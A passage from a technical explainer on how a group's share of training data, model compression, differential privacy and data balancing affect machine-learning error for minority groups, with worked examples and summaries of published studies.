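Raising the minority's share to 25 per cent lowers this part of the total error by a fifth. The minority's error has only a tenth of the weight in the total, but the minority starts with so few records that each new one reduces its error far more. In the proportional sample, adding a minority record lowers the total nine times as much as adding a majority record. A 25 per cent share minimises the total but still leaves the minority with three times the majority's error. Equal numbers of records remove that difference, but the total is then no lower than with a proportional sample.

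The result also applies to more than two groups. If four groups make up 68, 30, 1 and 1 per cent of the population, the best sample shares under the same assumptions are about 52, 35, 6 and 6 per cent. The second group, like the two smallest, should have more than its proportional share, even though it is larger than the average group.

The best mix depends on the constants. With *p* = 0.5, the minority of 10 per cent should form only 19 per cent of the data, and as *p* approaches zero, the best share approaches the group's prevalence. A minority that is easier to learn about needs fewer records. If *p* is 1 and the minority's *σ_g*² is a ninth of the majority's, its best share is 10 per cent. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, the exponents and constants often differed between groups and were hard to estimate, so the formula is more useful as a reason to consider over-sampling than for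 calculating an exact share.

### Groups that follow the same pattern

The argument fails if there is nothing specific to learn about the smaller group. Hardt acknowledged that additional records may benefit both groups if the two form one homogeneous population. In the formula, *σ_g* is then zero for both groups, and any mix of records works equally well.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy on that group. One of their models classified handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. They retrained its last layer on 11 datasets of the same size, in which a group's share rose in steps from 0 to 100 per cent. Changing the share of red digits made almost no difference to accuracy on red digits. But accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when their share was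 reduced, and the same happened with digits above five. A digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is odd, but learning to classify 2 and 3 does not teach a model to classify 8 and 9.

Results on real data also varied. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. A model for skin images was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none from that source. In general, a group's share of the retraining data mattered more when the model encoded the groups' data differently.

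Each model in these tests had first trained on a random selection of data from all the groups, so the tests do not show that builders can safely leave older patients out entirely. When the researchers trained models from scratch instead, a group's share of the data sometimes had ten times as much effect. They also compared broad categories, such as white and non-white people, so they could have missed differences between smaller ethnic groups. But the tests do show that a group with few records does not always get worse results.

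### Groups that are easier or harder to predict

A small group can also have a lower error than a large one because its outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose the minority in the sample of 10,000 has a floor of 0.05 and the majority a floor of 0.10. With the first terms from the earlier table, the minority's error is 0.095 and the majority's is 0.110. If the floors were swapped, the minority's error would be 0.145 and the majority's 0.060, and some of that gap would remain even with unlimited data.

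Rolf and colleagues used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Only a third of the training records came from women. But in the test data, 11 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men earned that much, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be wrong about a much smaller share of women than of men.

A model may therefore do badly on a group because the task is harder there rather than because the group is small. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares these explanations for languages. The researchers asked models to form the plurals of invented words. A language's grammatical complexity and its number of speakers both helped to predict accuracy, but the number of speakers was the better predictor. This suggests that a shortage of data is the main explanation, although the number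 of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text a language has.

### Whether enough data makes the shortage negligible

Another objection is that modern datasets are so large that even a small group has plenty of records. A random sample of a billion records would contain 50 million from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. With *σ_g*² = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the first term would be 0.00014 for that group and 0.00003 for the majority. The group's figure would still be 4.4 times the majority's, but both errors would be too small to matter.

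The objection is much weaker if error falls slowly as data is added. With *p* = 0.1, the first terms in the same enormous sample would be 0.17 and 0.13, and halving them would take about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times when *p* is 0.5. The objection also depends on the group having a reasonable share of the data, but many languages and countries have only a tiny share of the web.

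Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pictures with accompanying text from the web, then randomly sampled them to make datasets of 10 billion and 1 billion, so each group's share stayed about the same and only the number of examples changed. Telugu, an Indian language, made up 0.036 per cent of the data, compared with about 35 per cent for English. That is about 3.6 million Telugu examples in the 10-billion dataset and 36 million in the 100-billion dataset.

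Increasing a dataset from 10 to 100 billion examples significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, but not on standard tests based mainly on Western pictures. With the same amount of computing, one model's accuracy at identifying where a picture of a household item came from rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. Languages with little data also gained more than languages with plenty. Evidently, the better-represented groups had already gained most of what they could from more data, while the others had too few examples even in a dataset of 10 billion.

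This partly supports the objection, since more data helped the rarer groups to catch up. But a tenfold increase in data hardly changed the disparity in accuracy between homes with different incomes, which went from 29.9 to 29.0 in the smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest. Disparities between regions of the world were much smaller and fell in all three models, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 in the middle one. We would expect this pattern if the income gap comes mainly from a difference in floors.

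More training data can improve a language model's results for every group without bringing the groups closer together. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three collections of text and measured how well they predicted written English from different countries. When they trained a model of fixed size on more text, results for every country improved, but their positions relative to American English hardly changed. This resembles the constant ratio in the worked example.

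Changing the size of the model did alter the gaps, but it did not always help the groups that were behind. When the researchers increased model size and training data together, the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. In one collection, models did almost equally badly on text from Nigeria and Singapore at the smallest scale. After a hundredfold increase in computing, the gap with American English was about 5 per cent for Nigeria and 2 per cent for Singapore.

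Across ten varieties of English, these trends correlated closely (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when linguists collected the test texts. Held and colleagues take this as evidence that a group's share of the data affects how fast its results improve. But their models were small by current standards, and a model that predicts a country's text slightly worse may be just as useful to people there. Scale does narrow some gaps. On exam questions, the same models' results in the humanities moved much closer to their results in science and mathematics.

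*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which examines how well language models can simulate people's behaviour, reports a similar relationship. The more often a large training collection mentioned a region's biggest cities, the more closely results for that region followed a predictable trend as models improved (a correlation of 0.7). This is weaker evidence, because results can follow a predictable trend and still have high error.

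Tests of finished models also give mixed results. In *DialectLLM* (2026), larger models were better at recognising dialects of English, but the improvement levelled off at the largest sizes. Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, correctly identified Canadian English 33 per cent of the time and mistook it for American English 31 per cent. Some of these mistakes are understandable, since a short conversation can be valid in both dialects. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in several languages, differences in accuracy between languages shrank with model size in some model families and grew in others.

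Data alone may not help, partly because a small model can lack room for rare patterns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using a simple model that performs several tasks and can store only a limited number of features. They prove that, even with unlimited data, the best such model keeps the features with the highest "utility", which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with it.

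Suppose that 90 per cent of examples come from a common task with four useful features, which help by 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The other 10 per cent come from a rare task with two features, which help by 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each feature's benefit by its task's share of the examples gives utilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.045 for the common features, and 0.1 and 0.05 for the rare ones. A model with room for three features will store only common ones, however many examples of the rare task it sees. A model with room for five will store both rare features before the least useful common one.

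Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and inserted invented tasks into the training text at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In smaller models, training on ordinary text tended to overwrite what the model had just learned about a rare task before the next example arrived. Presenting the same number of examples in larger batches, spaced further apart, made learning worse.

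These were artificial tasks, not groups of people. In the mathematical version, the tasks also had no features in common, whereas most of what a model learns about one group of people usually applies to others. The results still show that a model may not learn a task even from many examples if they are a small part of the training data. The researchers suggest that increasing a rare task's share of the data may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

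## How a single model comes to fit the larger group

More records reduce the error from having few examples of a group, but they do not remove aggregation bias. When groups need different rules, a single model trained on all of them tends to fit the larger group, no matter how much data there is.

### Why the average favours the larger group

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error over all *n* training records. Let *θ* stand for the model's adjustable numbers and *R_g*(*θ*) for its average error on the *n_g* records from group *g*. Sorting the records by group turns the overall average into

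*R*(*θ*) = Σ *α_g* × *R_g*(*θ*)

where *α_g* is the group's allocation, *n_g*/*n*. If group A supplies 90 per cent of the records and group B 10 per cent, the average is 0.9 × *R_A* + 0.1 × *R_B*. Suppose a change to the model would cut B's error by 8 percentage points and raise A's by 1 point. The average would rise by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points, so training would reject the change.

Most software trains a model in small steps, guided by the gradient, which lists how fast the error changes as each adjustable number changes. The gradient has the same weights as the average:

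∇*R* = 0.9 × ∇*R_A* + 0.1 × ∇*R_B*

Training settles where this sum is zero, so ∇*R_B* = −9 × ∇*R_A*. At that point, a small adjustment could still reduce B's error nine times as fast as it raised A's, but the two effects cancel out in the average. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, prove that the smaller of two groups has a gradient at least as large as the other's when training settles. If one model fits both groups as well as possible, both gradients are zero and the groups' weights in the average do not matter.

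### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. In group A, which makes up 90 per cent of applicants, everyone who scores above 0.5 would repay a loan and nobody else would. In group B, the dividing line is 0.7. The model may use only one cutoff, *c*, for both groups.

If *c* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the model wrongly refuses the members of A who score between 0.5 and *c*, and wrongly approves the members of B who score between *c* and 0.7. Its average error is

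0.9 × (*c* − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.7 − *c*) = 0.8*c* − 0.38

This rises with *c*, so the best choice is the lowest value, 0.5.

| Cutoff | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 18% |

Among 1,000 applicants, a cutoff of 0.5 produces 20 mistakes, all in group B. A cutoff of 0.6 gives the groups equal error rates but produces 100 mistakes. Training on a billion records instead of a thousand would lead to the same cutoff if the group shares stayed the same.

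In this example, the model uses the cutoff that suits the larger group, however small its majority. The cutoff would stay at 0.5 if B made up 49 per cent of the records, but would jump to 0.7 at 51 per cent. Training that minimises squared error usually produces a compromise instead, as in the earlier example of a model that used a single number for two groups. That compromise is still closer to what suits the larger group.

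If the correct cutoff for B were instead 0.3, a cutoff of 0.5 would refuse every member of B who scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although all of them would repay. This could happen if the score depended on a test for which most members of A had paid for coaching, so that the same result indicated more ability in B than in A.

### Letting the model use group membership

A model that is given each applicant's group can use 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B and make no mistakes. Whether it should do so is a legal and ethical question as well as a technical one.

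American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race) from disparate impact (a neutral rule affecting groups unequally). In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) relate disparate treatment to measures of individual fairness and disparate impact to measures of group fairness. A single cutoff can cause disparate impact, but setting a separate cutoff for each group clearly treats people differently because of the trait. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cutoff scores on job-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

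With separate cutoffs, two applicants who both score 0.6 get different decisions only because they belong to different groups. One defence is that the score means something different in each group, so the applicants are not alike. One objection is that group membership probably stands in for something the lender could measure directly, such as income stability. Real groups are also never as uniform as the ones in this example. Whether separate cutoffs are fair also depends on why the groups differ. If B's records wrongly showed some people as having defaulted, a higher cutoff for B would repeat that mistake. Using age to predict Alzheimer's disease is easier to justify, because age itself raises the risk.

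A model may still use group membership when that field is left out, because other features, such as an address, can reveal it. Training a separate model for each group is not always better than training one model for everyone. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that, in preliminary tests, separate models made more errors on both groups, because each had fewer records to learn from and none from the other group.

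### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts to show which remedy could close a gap between groups. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make. Bias, a statistical term here that is distinct from representation bias, is the extra error that a training method's typical model makes compared with that best prediction. Variance is the extra error that arises because a model trained on a particular sample differs from the typical model.

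For squared error, the error on group *g* is simply *N_g* + *B_g* + *V_g*, so the gap between two groups is

|(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, some of the terms can lower the error, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where the typical model is wrong. In either case, differences between the groups can cancel out when they run in opposite directions, so equal error rates do not show that the model treats both groups equally well in every respect.

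| Part | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features say too little about the outcome | Measure better features |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit the group | Use a richer model |
| Variance | The model depends too much on which records it saw | Collect more records |

In the lending example, B's 20 per cent error is all bias, because the best possible prediction would use group membership. In the group scaling formula, noise and bias make up the error that remains even with unlimited data.

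If noise differs between groups, builders can make the groups' errors equal only by obtaining more information or accepting worse predictions than the best available. Some fairness methods make predictions worse, for instance by randomly changing some of the model's answers for one group. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

They tested their approach on three datasets. The first contained census records of 32,561 people, and a model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year without using sex as a feature. The model missed 44.8 per cent of high-earning women and 38.8 per cent of high-earning men, but it wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3 per cent of the other women and 11.1 per cent of the other men.

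Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40 per cent. The researchers extended this trend and estimated that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. By one estimate, noise was 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women, which suggests that men's incomes were harder to predict from these features.

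The researchers also looked for groups with an unusually large gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women but only 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. The researchers suggested dividing this broad occupation into narrower ones, which would give the model a better feature rather than more records.

The second dataset held notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, which a model used to predict who would die there. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up about 3 per cent of the total and white patients about 71 per cent. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups. Adding records seemed unlikely to reduce this error, so the researchers recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

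In the third test, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18 per cent of which were of books by women. Its average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that until the two were equal. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's, so collecting more reviews of women's books could probably close the gap.

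Chen and colleagues also estimated that noise was almost the same for both, at about 0.001. That figure is hard to believe, because it implies that enough reviews would let software predict ratings almost perfectly. They warn that noise is difficult to estimate from a limited sample. Bias is hard to measure for the same reason, but builders can compare two models without knowing the noise, since it is the same for both models.

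Variance is easier to estimate, by retraining a model on different samples of the data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of criminal records from the COMPAS dataset. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, two of these models were about as likely to disagree as to agree on whether the person would reoffend. After accounting for this instability, they concluded that most standard datasets in fairness research showed little unfairness to begin with. A gap that appears in a single trained model may therefore be partly due to chance in its training sample.

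### Shortcuts that work for most people

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer for most training records but fails for some people. Training minimises the average error, which rises very little when a shortcut fails only for a small group.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that shrinking a model harms its performance mostly on a small subset of examples. A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), also describes what looks like a shortcut in a full-size model. The researchers trained the model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85 per cent, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

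The model missed 62.65 per cent of blond men but 19.09 per cent of blond women. It had probably learned to treat signs that a person was a man as evidence against blond hair, although men's shorter hair may also have made the colour harder to see. Even a model that missed every blond man would lose only 0.85 percentage points of accuracy on pictures with the same mix of groups. Some training methods therefore minimise the error for the worst-performing group instead of the average error.

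### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs more cheaply. Pruning removes the weights, or adjustable numbers, that seem least important, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. Tran and colleagues use the groups' gradients to explain why this can harm small groups more. If compression changes the weights by an amount of size *D*, the extra error on group *g* is at most about

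‖∇*R_g*‖ × *D* + ½ × *λ_g* × *D*²

The first part depends on the size of the group's gradient, which tends to be larger for small groups. The second depends on *λ_g*, which measures how sharply the group's error curves upwards around the trained model. *λ_g* tends to be large when many of the group's cases lie near the decision boundary. The formula gives an upper limit, so a group with a large gradient may be unharmed or even benefit.

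In one experiment, researchers pruned weights from a model that classified faces by ethnicity. White people made up 42 per cent of the pictures, and accuracy for them stayed steady or rose as the researchers pruned more weights. Accuracy fell sharply for the category "Others", which made up 7 per cent of the pictures and had lower accuracy to begin with.

The evidence from the blond-hair model is mixed. When Hooker and colleagues removed 95 per cent of its weights, overall accuracy fell only from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent. The false positive rate rose by 6 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men. The increase for men is the best-known figure, but it was a rise from 0.93 to about 1.4 per cent of men without blond hair. The false negative rate rose more for women, from 19 to 27 per cent, than for men, from 63 to 68 per cent. Total error rose by about a quarter for both.

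In large language models, researchers have mostly compared languages. *M-Wanda* (2025) pruned Llama models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. When the share of weights removed increased from 45 to 50 per cent, perplexity rose substantially in all languages, especially under-represented ones. English avoided this rise when the researchers used only English calibration data, the sample of text that pruning software uses to help decide which weights to keep. Calibration data can therefore also introduce representation bias after training has finished.

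Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy at answering questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Much of the knowledge remained in the model. Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both with and without a list of options, the pruned model could answer 39 per cent only with the list, compared with 12 per cent in English. On a subset of questions, adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Recovery was harder in Bengali and Telugu, where ten randomly sampled answers included a correct one for only 12 per cent of the questions the pruned model had got wrong.

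Results for quantization depend on model size and the severity of compression. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) reported that performance typically fell more in languages outside the Indo-European family or not written in the Latin alphabet. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model quantized using English calibration text. Calibrating in other languages did not help significantly. No native speakers judged how natural the model's writing was, so the study could have missed some damage.

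Small models seem more fragile when compressed. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) stored the weights of models with under 4 billion parameters in three bits each. Perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Small corrections for each language reversed 70 to 83 per cent of the rise in perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17 to 28 per cent of the lost accuracy on exam questions.

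In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a quantized model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.6 per cent on Hindi and Yoruba questions, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because it had stopped producing valid answers. Languages with a large share of the training data were sometimes affected too. The researchers also blame software that splits words in some scripts into many small pieces, which makes the sequence longer and lets errors build up.

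*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found less cause for concern on more practical tasks. It compared the effects of compression on English and other languages in 40 combinations of model and task. Other languages did significantly worse in nine, eight of which involved writing descriptions of web domains. The average difference on that task was 22.7 percentage points, partly because the model had to translate an opening phrase for the other languages but not for English. On most other tasks it was between 0.2 and 2.7 points.

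### Privacy training

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by guaranteeing that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the likely results of training. A number called *ε* sets the limit, and a smaller *ε* means stricter privacy. The usual method shrinks, or "clips", the gradient from each record if it exceeds a maximum size, then adds random noise to the total.

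Clipping can shift the model further towards the larger group. Suppose that each record in A has a gradient of size 1 and each record in B has one of size 9 in the opposite direction. If 90 per cent of the records are from A, the two groups' pulls are equal (0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9) and cancel out, so the model doesn't change. Clipping gradients to a maximum size of 1 leaves A's pull at 0.9 but cuts B's to 0.1, so the model moves towards A. The random noise then makes B's weaker pull harder to detect.

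Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to show that differentially private training can lower accuracy more for a thinly sampled group. They cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, so that a random batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Ordinary training reached 97 per cent accuracy on 8s and 99 per cent on 2s. Private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, reached 77 per cent on 8s and 98 per cent on 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93 per cent, so most of the loss came from combining them.

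*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this finding with a mathematical analysis of simple networks, but other studies have found that the smaller group does not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports exceptions in two datasets about people and suggests that the complexity of each group's data also matters. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took models already trained on other images and trained them privately on medical images. The resulting gaps between demographic groups were no larger than those in non-private models.

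Demelius and colleagues found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap in four of the six datasets they tested. Tuning settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training reduced the gap in three datasets but removed the added unfairness in only one. The results also depended on the measure. In census income data, the accuracy gap widened but the gap in how well the model ranked people did not.

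In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained models to detect five findings in 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They used the same ranking measure as the ECG study described earlier, but on a scale where guessing scores 50. Under the strictest privacy setting, the score for the worst-served sex or age group fell by 5.9 points if the model had first learned from other chest X-rays, and by 17.7 points if it had first learned from everyday photographs. A model that starts with relevant knowledge has less to learn from the clipped and noisy gradients.

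The gap between age groups grew for three of the five starting points, in one case from 5.0 to 6.2 points. It shrank from 4.8 to 3.6 for models that started with random weights, but these did little better than guessing for any group.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studied software that learns from real records to produce artificial ones. Modelling each group separately generally made the results fairer, but under strict privacy protections it served the minority worse when the groups differed in size.

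There is much less evidence about private training of language models. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma-1B, to their knowledge the only public language model trained privately from the start. It showed less preference for stereotyped sentences than similar non-private models, but it was not consistently less biased when writing text, answering questions or classifying people's records. Most of these tests measured stereotyping, not whether the model made more errors for people with little text in its training data.

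## When more data from a group improves its results

A model usually performs worse on a group that is almost absent from its training data, and adding some records from that group helps a lot. Further records may help, make no difference or occasionally do harm. Many developers try to make a model fair by balancing its training data, so that every group has the same number of records. Experiments only partly support this approach, and error rates often still differ between groups after balancing.

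Most of these experiments keep the size of the dataset fixed and change the mix, so each extra record from one group replaces a record from another. If results for women stay the same as women's share of the data rises, the model learns no more about women from women's records than from men's. A larger dataset might still improve results for both.

### Five datasets with a changing mix

Rolf and colleagues, whose formula for a group's error appeared earlier, ran this kind of experiment on five datasets.

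| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing in a picture moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | The star rating that goes with a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a certificate in an online course | Students with at most secondary education, other students | 3,897 |
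| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | Women, men | 10,771 |

In CIFAR-4, error across the whole population rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10 per cent or more than about 80 per cent of the training data. In ISIC, it rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20 per cent. Between these extremes it changed little. In the other three datasets, a shortage of one group harmed the overall result less, but the best mix still included both groups.

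Each group's error changed much more than the overall error, because one group's gain roughly cancelled the other's loss. Builders can therefore often choose a data mix that suits the worse-served group without raising the average error much. This fits the earlier result that the mix with the lowest total error often over-represents a minority.

How much a group's own records helped varied widely between datasets. For animals in CIFAR-4, the fitted exponent *p* was 0.47, so doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the first term of the formula by about 28 per cent. For women in Adult it was 0.018, so doubling the number of women would cut that term by only about 1 per cent. These are rough estimates.

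The researchers also tested whether builders could find a good mix before paying for a full dataset. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre, fitted the formula to it and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. They then trained models on new samples of between 5,000 and 40,000 reviews. On average over ten trials, the calculated mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal numbers or the genres' natural shares did, without raising the overall error.

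But the recommended mix was very unstable. For a new sample of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02 to 4 per cent across the ten pilot samples. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002 to 82 per cent. A company would normally have only one pilot sample and could not tell where in this range its answer fell. The researchers advise using the calculation as one consideration among many, especially if the full dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

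### Sex balance in chest X-rays

The best-known evidence for balancing comes from medicine. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They raised women's share of the training images from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the numbers of images and of cases of each disease constant, so having fewer sick patients could not explain a change in results.

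Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex supplied 25 per cent of the images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced dataset. But models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone. A group therefore gained little once it supplied half the data, which resembles the flat middle range in Rolf and colleagues' results. The researchers saw the same tendency in a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other types of model.

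Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that a balanced dataset gave the best performance for both sexes, but this does not mean that both sexes get equally good results. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, compared the sexes directly in the same two collections. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so the researchers used only one per patient, choosing an image that showed the disease where possible. They trained models on data with 0, 50 or 100 per cent women.

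Women's share of the training images strongly affected the results for some diseases, but it did not explain all the gaps. In the NIH images, models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men, even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they detected it better in women, whatever the ratio of women to men in the training images.

One suggested cause is that breast tissue casts a shadow over part of the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this shadow can confuse human radiologists too. But if anatomy were the main cause, the gap should run in the same direction in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. The test is imperfect because the crop also removed part of the lungs.

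The researchers also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of where the training images came from. This suggests that the gap comes from the collections themselves, so adding women to the training data would be unlikely to close it.

Weng and colleagues could not identify the cause, but wrong labels are one possibility. Software had extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and the researchers found signs that it had often marked sick patients as having no disease, especially in the NIH collection. If these mistakes were more common for one sex, they would distort the measured gap.

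Another possibility is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, in both collections, models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as healthy, so they did worse on people with untreated pneumothorax, who most need a diagnosis. If a larger share of men than women with pneumothorax had drains in a collection, a model that relied on drains would seem better at detecting the disease in men.

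### When one group is harder to predict

Equal numbers may also be the wrong target when a task is harder for one group. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, call a group "harder" if a model trained on balanced data is less accurate for it. They first created artificial data about women and men and gave some of the women the wrong training label. The best mix was half women and half men when no labels were wrong, and it contained more women as they changed more labels. The mix with the smallest gap between the groups also had the highest overall accuracy.

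More records helped here because random mistakes, unlike consistent ones, tend to average out.

The researchers then used photographs of celebrities in which half of each sex had blond hair. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men was less accurate at recognising blond hair in men than in women. Raising men's share to 80 per cent cut the gap by 3.4 percentage points and slightly increased overall accuracy. In CheXpert, results differed little between the sexes when the data were balanced, and the best mix for detecting signs of lung disease was 60 per cent women. Equal numbers were not the best choice in either dataset, though these are only two datasets.

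### When another group's records work better

In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) studied software that outlines organs in abdominal scans. They trained models on scans of only one sex, or of only people under 50 or only people over 70, then tested each model on both sexes or both age groups. Their main score measured how much the software's outline of an organ overlapped with the correct one.

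In one collection of scans, models trained only on women scored about 6 per cent lower on men's kidneys than models trained only on men, as expected from a shortage of men. But in another collection, models trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys 1.25 per cent better than models trained only on women did. In both collections, models trained on people over 70 also did better on the left kidneys of people under 50.

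The researchers suggest that variety matters more than the patients' sex. In the first collection, men's kidneys varied more in size, with a standard deviation of 80 millilitres compared with 69 for women's. A model trained on kidneys of many sizes may perform better on new ones. This explanation is tentative because the measurements come from a different collection than the one in which all-male training significantly improved results for women. The study also made 64 comparisons for sex and age, counting two measures of accuracy, so about three could look significant by chance.

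### Balancing outcomes as well as groups

Some developers balance a dataset for another reason, to break a link between a group and an outcome. Suppose a dataset contains 500 women and 500 men, and 250 of the women but only 50 of the men have blond hair. Although the groups are equal in size, a model can still learn the shortcut described earlier, that men are rarely blond.

Joint balancing removes this link. It gives each record the weight

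P(*Y*) × P(*Z*) / P(*Y*, *Z*)

where *Y* is the label and *Z* is the group. In this example, 30 per cent of all the people have blond hair, so there would be 150 blond men if hair colour and sex were unrelated. Each of the 50 blond men therefore counts three times, and each of the 250 blond women counts 0.6 times. After weighting, 30 per cent of each sex has blond hair.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, examined when balancing training data works. In one test, models had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, and the researchers added a strip of coloured noise that usually matched the answer. On pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, a model trained on the original data was 38 per cent accurate for the worst combination of colour and digit. Joint balancing raised this to 84 per cent.

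In another test, joint balancing failed. The noise in each picture was blue if the digit belonged to the first of two classes, if a second factor was present, or both, and red otherwise. Balancing made the four combinations of class and factor equally common, but colour remained a useful clue because two-thirds of the pictures with blue noise belonged to the first class and all those with red noise belonged to the second. When the researchers tested the model on pictures where colour no longer depended on the digit, its accuracy for the worst combination was zero.

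The researchers prove that joint balancing works if two conditions hold in the balanced data. The features unrelated to the group must contain all the useful information about the label. Among records with the same label, those features must also have the same distribution in every group. Even then, the model must learn to rely on those features, and balancing cannot guarantee that it will. On the celebrity photographs, joint balancing raised accuracy for the worst combination of sex and hair colour from 31 to 67 per cent, still below the overall accuracy of 84 per cent. The researchers suspect that other attributes linked to hair colour caused the remaining gap.

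### The latent separation hypothesis

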